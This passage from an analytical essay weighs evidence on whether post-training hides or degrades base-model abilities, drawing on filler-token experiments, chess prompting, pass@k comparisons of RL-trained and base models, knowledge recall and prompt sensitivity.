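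Sachan doubted both explanations. He saw no clear reason why filler should resemble pretraining data more than post-training data, except that pretraining covers a much wider range of text. GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF, and Claude had gone through a similar process in which an AI model supplies the feedback, yet neither benefited from filler. He would also have been surprised if training had left a router so inefficient that odd text could add 10 points on normal mathematics problems. He did note, in favour of the RLHF explanation, that assistant-like filler such as "happy to help" had no strong effect, although he tried it in only one experiment.

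Gwern answered that weaker models might do too badly on these problems for any difference to show, and that AI feedback distorts a model much less than human feedback does. Both replies could be true, but each adds an assumption to explain an exception. If the RLHF explanation is right, the base version of GPT-4 should do better on GSM8K than the tuned version when neither writes any reasoning, and it should gain little or nothing from filler. Nobody in the discussion could check this.

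### The non-rhyming poem

To support his view of human feedback, Gwern reported that he had asked ChatGPT dozens of times for a non-rhyming poem and always got one that rhymed, even after he pointed out the mistake. Claude wrote one correctly when asked. He then gave gpt-3.5-turbo the same request, with and without a prefix of about 30 lines of the letter "a". Four of the five poems written with the prefix didn't rhyme, compared with one of six without it.

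Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven. Five of the 11 poems had the prefix, and five didn't rhyme. If the prefix made no difference, all 462 ways to choose which five poems had it would be equally likely. In 31 of them, at least four of the non-rhyming poems fall in the prefix group. The two-sided test also counts the six in which none do, because that outcome is less likely than the actual result. The p-value is therefore 37/462, or about 0.08.

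This result is suggestive but does not meet the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, and it depends heavily on single poems. The p-value would have been about 0.015 if the one rhyming poem in the prefix group had not rhymed, and about 0.24 if one more in that group had.

Extra computation is a poor explanation for this result. Sachan's filler came after the question, so the model could work on the question while writing the filler. Gwern's came before the request, and a transformer's calculations at one token can't use later tokens, so the letters could only have changed how the model treated the request. Another participant mentioned that long runs of repeated letters could make GPT-3 and GPT-4 produce what looked like random pieces of training data, which also suggests that such input can disrupt chat behaviour.

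But the experiment doesn't show that the input had to be strange, because Gwern didn't try a prefix of ordinary prose, which might have weakened the tendency to rhyme just as well. Another user got a non-rhyming poem from GPT-4 on the second try by first asking whether it could write poems that don't rhyme, so the model evidently had the ability.

### When filler adds useful computation

In Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, the models that learned to use filler had never been through RLHF.

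They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of number tuples and must decide whether any three of them sum to a number ending in zero in every position. For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) qualify because both positions add up to 10.

A list of 12 tuples contains 220 triples, too many for a small model to check while it reads the list. With a row of dots before the answer, the model can use each dot to compute the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third tuple completes the triple. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them its accuracy stayed low, even though Pfau and colleagues trained that version for five times as many steps.

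This answers Gwern's initial objection to filler. Although the dots are identical, the network's internal states at those positions differ and can hold intermediate results. It also weakens his argument that a benefit from extra computation should appear in nearly all models or none. The small transformer learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions that split the puzzle into parallel parts. More natural step-by-step solutions were not enough. So some models could have learned to use filler while others have not.

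However, Pfau and colleagues explain that filler, unlike a long enough chain of thought, can't help a transformer with problems that need a long series of dependent steps, such as working out the final order of a row of objects after many swaps.

Commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but the paper left open whether larger models would. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped run Sachan's initial experiments, reported that many recent models solved more math problems when the prompt contained filler or repeated the question, even though they wrote no reasoning before the answer.

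The extra-computation explanation fits Greenblatt's result best. When a model first processes a question, its calculations at the early words can't take the later words into account. If the question is repeated, the model can process every word of the second copy with the whole question available. The benefit was nearly absent in 2023 but appeared in many later models, as one would expect if more capable models are better at using the extra positions.

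The RLHF explanation fits the repeated question less well. A repeated question is unusual, but it is still a readable request in a normal conversation, and far less strange than 30 lines of a single letter. If repetition also helps, a prompt doesn't have to be strange to improve scores. Ordinary prompt sensitivity could explain some of the gains, because any change to a prompt can change a score. But we would expect it to lower scores about as often as it raises them, and it doesn't explain why many models would improve.

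RLHF could still contribute to the gain. Researchers could measure its contribution by giving the same filler to a base model and its tuned version. If both improved equally, post-training would not explain the gain. If only the tuned model improved, and it ended up level with the base model, Gwern's explanation would become much more credible.

### Chess as text to continue

Chess allows a more natural change of format. Players record games as numbered lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and many of these records are online. To continue a record plausibly, a model has to produce a legal and sensible move. Chat users more often ask the model to choose a move.

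In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues plain text instead of taking part in a conversation. Slatton (2023) had earlier failed to get competent chess from GPT-4, even with descriptions of the board and written reasoning. He estimated that the new model played at around 1800 Elo, a rating scale on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score about 64%. The model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level he rated at 1700, lost to the next level, and never attempted an illegal move. He concluded that only the chat models trained with RLHF were unable to play.

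gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an instruction-tuned model, as Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models*, but that conclusion treats it as a base model. Its success shows that instruction tuning doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to play chess. It differs from the chat models in both post-training and format, and OpenAI hasn't provided a matched pair of models that would separate the two effects.

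The contrast attracted more attention in November 2024, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. According to a summary of the results, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than every other model, and newer, generally more capable chat models did badly.

The test conditions varied between models. OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, after which the program picked one at random. The open-weight models were compressed and ran at a different temperature. They also played much worse if the prompt ended with a space, which shows that tiny changes in format can hurt a model for reasons unrelated to chat training. These differences make the exact ranking unreliable, but they seem too small to explain why one older model did so much better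 than the rest.

### Recovering the ability to play

A week later, Dynomight published a follow-up that attributed much of the gap to the chat format. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that extensive changes to the prompt made GPT-4o, a chat model, almost as good at chess as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that mattered most were including three examples of a game position with a valid reply and having GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

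Individual games fit the description "almost as good". Records on the chess website Lichess (2024) show that GPT-4o with both changes beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on November 19 and lost to it in another game dated two days later.

Three examples can't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability it showed. This is better evidence of a hidden ability than the filler experiments, because the improvement was large and the task has clear rules. The reason the changes worked is less clear. Examples show the model what kind of answer to give, as the task-inference account would predict. Repeating the moves recreates a game record in the response, so the next move continues familiar text. But it also gives the model another pass over the game, like a repeated question in Greenblatt's study, and that could help even if post-training had hidden nothing.

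In replies to readers, Dynomight interpreted a public post by an OpenAI employee as evidence that fine-tuning on 100 examples could raise the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess. That is far too few examples to teach competent chess from nothing. However, *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that the way a prompt presented the chess position strongly affected how well gpt-3.5-turbo played, and that the difference persisted after fine-tuning. A little training can therefore reveal an ability in one prompt format while leaving much of it hidden in another.

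An earlier account, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, describes a special prompt that let the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT play legal chess. The prompt made much less difference to GPT-4, which by then could play legally for a long time without it. Its author remembered GPT-4 needing the prompt some months before. If that memory is right, OpenAI's updates may have reduced the model's dependence on format, though the account doesn't include a controlled comparison of GPT-4 before and after them.

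The results of these comparisons depend heavily on whether the models make legal moves. When the programmer Adam Karvonen had GPT-4 play gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, GPT-4 lost many games because it proposed illegal moves. A model can propose an illegal move because it has misread the position, even if it would choose well in a position it understood. Repeating the moves may help mainly by preventing such errors.

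### How much comes from the training data

The competing explanation is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on more or better chess data. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess game records, filtered to games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison suggests that this explains why no other developer's models had shown any skill at chess by November 2024. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar games, but this would be consistent with its estimated rating of about 1800.

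Training data can explain why OpenAI's models played chess better than others, but not why GPT-4 played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4's pretraining data included the selected games, yet it still lost when it played as a chat model. The format, the post-training or both must have kept it from using those games well.

Dynomight found a much smaller gap in chess skill between the base and chat versions of open-weight models. This is evidence against a general rule that chat training ruins chess ability, but the base versions may just have had little skill to lose. A useful test would compare a base model that plays well with a chat model made from it, giving each the same games both as plain records and as conversations.

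Some readers of the first post suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to a chess engine or added chess games to its fine-tuning data. They offered no direct evidence of an engine. Extra fine-tuning data is harder to dismiss. It would make the model a chess specialist, so comparing it with ordinary chat models would be unfair. But it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o played almost as well when given a better prompt.

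### Chat models at the board in 2025 and 2026

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their chess games against an opponent that moves at random. The models choose their actions within a conversation, and the benchmark records wins and losses as well as whether the moves are legal and how good they are. This tests instruction-following and chess together, so a model that knows good moves can still score badly if it handles the conversation poorly.

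A random opponent may also make a model play worse. Someone who knows the rules should beat such an opponent easily, but in an earlier test of this kind most models drew most of their games, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, won only 47%. Gwern suspected that the random moves were partly responsible. Game records rarely contain random play, and a model that imitates these records may respond to senseless moves as if both players were weak.

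Casual tests of whether ChatGPT can play chess have given conflicting results. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both lost to an Atari 2600 chess program in games set up by an engineer, Robert Caruso. Anand's undated blog post *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600* puts ChatGPT at the level of a solid club player after games against Stockfish.

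These ratings depend on the rating the tester assigns to each Stockfish level. Anand equates level 4 with about 1350 and level 5 with about 1450, while Slatton used 1700 and 2000. If both meant the same settings, the 2023 model that beat level 4 and lost to level 5 would rate about 1400 on Anand's scale. That is below his estimate for ChatGPT, so the apparent decline from 1800 to 1600 could be an improvement.

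Illegal moves remained a problem in 2026. According to a summary of the ChessBench leaderboard from July, which a Claude model wrote at a user's request, the best model forfeited up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, and weaker frontier models forfeited up to about a third. The summary is a weak source, and the figures don't show whether these models made more illegal moves than their base models would have.

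## Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Chess is a single skill, and most of the chess results come from closed models whose base versions outsiders can't run. A broader test is to compare a base model with its tuned version on reasoning problems, first on ones similar to those in post-training and then on unfamiliar ones. If the strong version of the critics' claim is right, the tuned model will score below its base model on the unfamiliar problems. The weak version requires only that the tuned model's score drop more than the base model's.

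### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from university entrance tests to a sommelier's certificate. The base version averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. Scores on individual exams differed much more than the averages, and the RLHF version did worse on 15 exams and better on 13.

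| Exam | Base | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AMC 10 (mathematics competition) | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |

Gwern cited the calculus result when he argued that RLHF had made GPT-4 worse at mathematics. The exam has 45 multiple-choice questions, and the two percentages correspond to 30 and 26 right answers. Suppose the RLHF version missed four questions that the base version got right, and the two agreed on the rest. If the versions were equally good, all four questions would still favour the same one one time in eight, so the gap could easily be chance. Across the six mathematics exams in the table, scores rose by an average of about one point after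 RLHF.

OpenAI's prompts began with several solved problems, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. Base models work well with such prompts, so the comparison was reasonably fair to the base version. The format also weakens Gwern's use of the calculus score, because if text that doesn't look like a chat could restore lost mathematical ability, these prompts should already have restored it.

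Past exam papers and practice questions are common online, so the exams hardly count as unfamiliar problems. GSM8K wasn't unfamiliar to GPT-4 either, because OpenAI included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training data.

### Open-weight models on school and clinical mathematics

Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved at least once in 20 attempts, with zero and with eight worked examples in the prompt.

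| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
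| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, by 27 to 33 points in the five largest pairs. With eight examples, no base model led by more than four points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on examples to bring out their reasoning, while base models reason well without them.

Math-Perturb Hard tests less familiar mathematics with 279 problems that look like known ones but are changed so that the usual method of solution fails. Tuned Kimi K2 scored 94.2% on Math-500 but 76.3% on Math-Perturb Hard, and tuned Llama 3 70B dropped from 59.8% to 22.2%. This seems to support the weak version of the claim, but the paper gives no Math-Perturb Hard scores for base models, which might have dropped just as far. The size of the drop also depends on the scoring program. For tuned Qwen3-14B, it was 38 points under one program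 and 16 under another.

The paper does include base models in its results on MedCalc, a benchmark of more than 1,000 clinical calculations, such as drug dosages and risk scores. Without examples, base models outscored the tuned models in six of the eight pairs, by 6.8 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.1 for Kimi K2. With one worked example, base models led in seven pairs, and these two leads grew to 19.1 and 14.6 points. At face value, these results support the strong version. They also conflict with the idea that examples are enough for the tuned models to match the base models.

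### Weaknesses of the comparison

The tuned models' GSM8K scores without examples are implausibly low as measures of their ability, and the models could probably solve many more of these grade-school problems. Tuned Kimi K2 solved 67.6%, while tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller, solved 84.8%. Eight examples raised Kimi K2's score to 95.8%, though they can't have taught arithmetic to a trillion-parameter model.

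The paper's appendix describes procedures that could have caused this. Base models wrote freely, and a small language model then extracted the final answer. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and their answer into separate fields of a JSON object. A correct answer in the wrong field, or with extra words around it, could have counted as a failure, and worked examples may have helped just by showing the expected format. The appendix includes the instructions for tuned models but doesn't mention a chat template, so these models may also have been used outside their usual chat format.

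The difference in sampling methods also favoured the base models. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which removes nearly all randomness. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a model sampling at this temperature picks the less likely one about once in 3,300 draws. The tuned models' 20 attempts were therefore often close to 20 copies of one attempt, while the base models began each attempt with a different token. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

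Unequal sampling probably matters even more on MedCalc, because many clinical scores are small whole numbers. If a score can be any whole number from 0 to 9, 20 random guesses will include the right value 88% of the time. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% on diagnosis questions but 5.0% on dates and 10.0% on dosages, a pattern that lucky guessing would produce. Kimi K2's base version beat its tuned version by 28 points on diagnosis but trailed it by 11 on laboratory calculations.

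Some of the MedCalc results also look like copying errors. Without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, although they come from different developers and scored 30 points apart on GSM8K. Base Qwen3-0.6B with one example has the same score in every category as base Qwen3-8B without any. These duplicates affect the base models' two largest leads in the no-example results.

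The Math-500 results are less favourable to base models. Under Math-Verify, the second of the two scoring programs, the tuned model led in five of the eight pairs, by up to 31 points, tied in one, and trailed by less than a point in the other two. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. It rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. The paper is good evidence that the test procedure can determine which model scores higher, but weak evidence that tuning makes models reason worse.

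### The pass@k dispute

Even with identical sampling, the number of attempts allowed can reverse a comparison between models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this effect to argue that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models new reasoning abilities. Their results concern RLVR, which trains models on checkable answers rather than human feedback.

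Their measure is pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they drew $n$ responses, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of $k$ responses includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 responses are correct, for example, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

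Suppose a benchmark has two problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 30% chance of solving the first and a 2% chance of solving the second. Reinforcement learning raises the first chance to 90% but reduces the second to zero.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The RL-trained model succeeds almost three times as often on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. The RL-trained model has become more reliable on one problem and can no longer solve the other.

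Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in real models. They compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with versions trained with RLVR but no SFT. Both versions were given the same prompt, without worked examples, and were sampled at the same temperature, so the comparison avoids the main flaws in the GSM8K study. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

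They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. They then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which they treated as unfamiliar material.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
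| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These results contradict the strong version of the claim when the model gets one attempt per question. Accuracy on MATH500 more than doubled, although none of the training problems came from it. Later gains were mostly limited to the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new problems of the same kind, while the share of new problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points.

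The lost problems matter most when someone can easily check many attempts, as with computer code or formal proofs. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But in a sample of coding problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had not. The starting models in the coding and visual tests had all already been instruction-tuned.

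Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved its scores at large $k$ slightly, but the base model still did better. If the training had only sharpened the model's probabilities, the higher temperature should have undone the loss. More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests that a penalty should preserve rare solutions, so this is another sign that actual training can depart from the optimum.

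### Did the base model really solve the problem?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduces the crossovers but finds that base models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. RL-trained models had a much clearer advantage on this measure, and their scores stayed high even when several automated checks all had to approve the reasoning. However, the checker was an 8-billion-parameter language model, which could misjudge the reasoning.

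Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. They checked GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also found crossovers in programming, where luck is a poor explanation because a program must pass a set of tests.

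But one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning contains errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73. It had some understanding of the method, but a strict marker would not accept the solution. A single case can't overturn the coding results, but it shows how easily even a careful reader can miss such errors.

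Another part of the argument uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model. For a response of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

The RL-trained model's responses to two AIME24 problems had low perplexity under the base model, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was likely to write them itself. This is a weak test because perplexity averages over tokens. If a base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If it instead gives one of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, but the model will almost never produce that token.

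Such steps could be important, because reinforcement learning seems to change few of a model's choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which inserting the RL-trained model's tokens at a few decision points in the base model's text recovered most of the gain in accuracy. It also cites a finding that a short opening such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain for Qwen3. This resembles the chess results, in which changing the prompt brought out an ability the model already had.

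### Better odds or new abilities

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the argument that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. It also describes opposing results and calls the dispute unresolved. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time, even though every token in the solution was already possible for the base model.

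*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes the model better at small tasks it can already do, until it can combine them into long solutions that it couldn't produce before. If that is right, the largest gains should appear on problems that are somewhat too hard for the base model. Those gains would be hard to see on a benchmark where the base model already solves almost every problem within 256 attempts.

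*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled study using artificial problems with a known number of operations. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, pass@128 also rose on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20. So in this setting, the model learned to solve unfamiliar problems that the base model rarely or never solved in 128 attempts.

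Problems that are far too hard don't help, because the usual algorithms score a group of responses to one problem and reward those above the group's average. If all the responses fail, none is above average, so there is nothing to learn from. With eight responses and a 2% chance of success on each, all eight fail 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as one reason standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits, and reports that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can move those limits.

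The results of longer training are mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under scoring that ignored format, so the model's reasoning had improved too. In the same paper, a small Qwen model answered 29 GSM8K problems correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. However, it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, so they were not far beyond its ability, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

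*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to intermediate pretraining checkpoints and improved both pass@1 and pass@32, which it interprets as evidence that the training expanded what the model can do. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, since many of their crossovers occurred at more than 32 attempts.

Pass@k also can't show which kinds of problem a model has learned to solve. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 is balanced because it joins two equally simple parts, while 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)) = 76 nests each part inside the next. Models trained only with reinforcement learning learned balanced expressions before nested ones and went on to solve games with more numbers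 and with expression shapes they had not seen in training. They continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right, as in the second example.

Other attempts to make models combine skills were less successful. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When SFT included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

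*OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that differed to varying degrees from their training material. After reinforcement learning on individual skills, models often solved more than 69% of new problems that needed one of those skills, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These results fit the weak version of the critics' claim, because the trained model's lead disappeared as the problems became less familiar. They don't fit the strong version, because the model could hardly solve such problems before training and so had little ability to lose.

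Based on results of this kind, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that developers use mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, to teach the basic skills that reinforcement learning can later combine. On this view, a model that fails to improve may have lacked the necessary skills from the start, in which case its failure would not be evidence that post-training removed them.

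### Recall of structured knowledge

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning improved recall of factual knowledge. Critics also suspect it of doing the opposite, weakening factual knowledge while improving reasoning. Most of the paper's comparisons were between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which are both tuned, so they don't directly measure what a base model loses in tuning.

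One of their benchmarks, MedConceptsQA, tests the meanings of medical codes. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. The researchers then told both models to work through the classification first. For code 57.95, this means identifying the chapter, then the range of codes that starts at 57.0, and finally the procedure, replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 71.7%, and the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. DeepSeek-V3 evidently already contained the meanings of many codes that the answer-only prompt failed to elicit.

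For one family, Qwen2.5-32B, the results include the base model:

| Version | Answer only | Chain of thought | Through the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Chat | 37.9% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 51.3% | 50.5% |

The base model scored lowest under every prompt, although its score nearly doubled when the prompt led it through the classification. Much of its knowledge was hard to reach, and post-training made it easier to use, as Lambert's elicitation theory predicts. Because the tuned versions went through several training stages, the table can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

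To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts that it didn't know. They then tested it on facts that are common in large text collections but that it had failed to recall in three runs. The test facts involved different kinds of relation from the training facts, so the training could not have taught them. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 10.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 0.96% after SFT on the same data. It still missed nearly 90% of them, but the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can uncover knowledge without teaching it again.

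Most of the benefit seems to come from training the model on its own current attempts. When the researchers repeatedly sampled new responses, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them, it reached 9.6%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning. With only one round, it reached 2.4%. Distilled models instead learn from another model's written reasoning. In 40 wrong answers from a distilled Qwen model, the most common failure was to write words such as "wait" without giving up the first guess. Distillation had consistently raised pass@k in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so its benefits for reasoning may not extend to recall.

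The advantage of reasoning models also depended on the depth of the search. Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to find the nearest category that contained two given patent codes, and scored the path through the classification from 0 to 1. When the path had only two links, the chat model scored 0.865 and the reasoning model 0.725. The reasoning model scored higher from four links onwards, and led by 0.107 at six. Each depth had only 20 questions, so the exact depth at which the reasoning model overtakes the chat model is uncertain.

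## Sensitivity to the wording and format of prompts

Critics complain that a tuned model's results shift more than its base model's when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. DeepSeek-V3 did better on medical codes when the prompt led it through the classification. That gain isn't a sign of brittleness, because the prompt added useful guidance.

### What researchers change and how they measure the effect

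A prompt can change in at least four ways without a deliberate change of meaning:

- *Spelling*: the user mistypes a few words of the question.
- *Template*: the layout around the question changes, for example from "Answer:" to "ANSWER::" or from "A." to "A)".
- *Paraphrase*: the question itself uses different words.
- *Tone*: the request becomes more or less polite or formal, or switches to another dialect.

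Changes to a prompt's template, such as an extra colon, are the cleanest test of sensitivity to prompt style because they don't change the prompt's meaning. Paraphrases are less reliable because a new verb can slightly change what the prompt asks for, and a change of tone gives the model information about the writer.

One common measure is the spread of accuracy across prompts, which Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023 as the gap between a model's average scores with the best and worst of many templates. If accuracy is 75% with the best template and 55% with the worst, the spread is 20 points. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) points out that accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer under every template from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. The spread can also make weak models look better than they are, because a model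 that guesses at random under every template has a spread close to zero.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore measure how much the probability of a response changes when a different version of the prompt comes before it. Their index also works for open-ended requests, because it doesn't need a correct answer.

### The POSIX index

Take $N$ versions of a prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. The sensitivity of the model to this set of prompts is

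$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

The POSIX score is the average of $\psi$ over all the prompt sets in a dataset. Each term in $\psi$ compares a response's probability given the prompt that produced it with its probability given another version of that prompt. Dividing by the response's length makes short and long responses comparable.

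Suppose the two prompts are "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?", and the model gives these responses:

| Response | Tokens | Probability after its own prompt | Probability after the other prompt | Log ratio, absolute | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra." | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| "Canberra." | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

With two prompts, the factor in front of the sum is one half, so $\psi = (0.23+0.35)/2 \approx 0.29$. Swapping the prompts changes the probability of a typical token by a factor of about $e^{0.29}$, or 1.3. Both responses name the right city, but the score is well above zero because POSIX measures how much the prompt affects the model's wording, not just its answer.

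### Four pairs of base and tuned models

Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for the base and tuned versions of four open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 everyday requests from Alpaca. For each prompt they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models wrote five tokens for each MMLU question and 30 for each Alpaca request. The table gives the scores for prompts without worked examples, with the base model first.

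| Task and change | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling | 0.083 → 0.082 | 0.086 → 0.087 | 0.065 → 0.105 | 0.197 → 0.527 |
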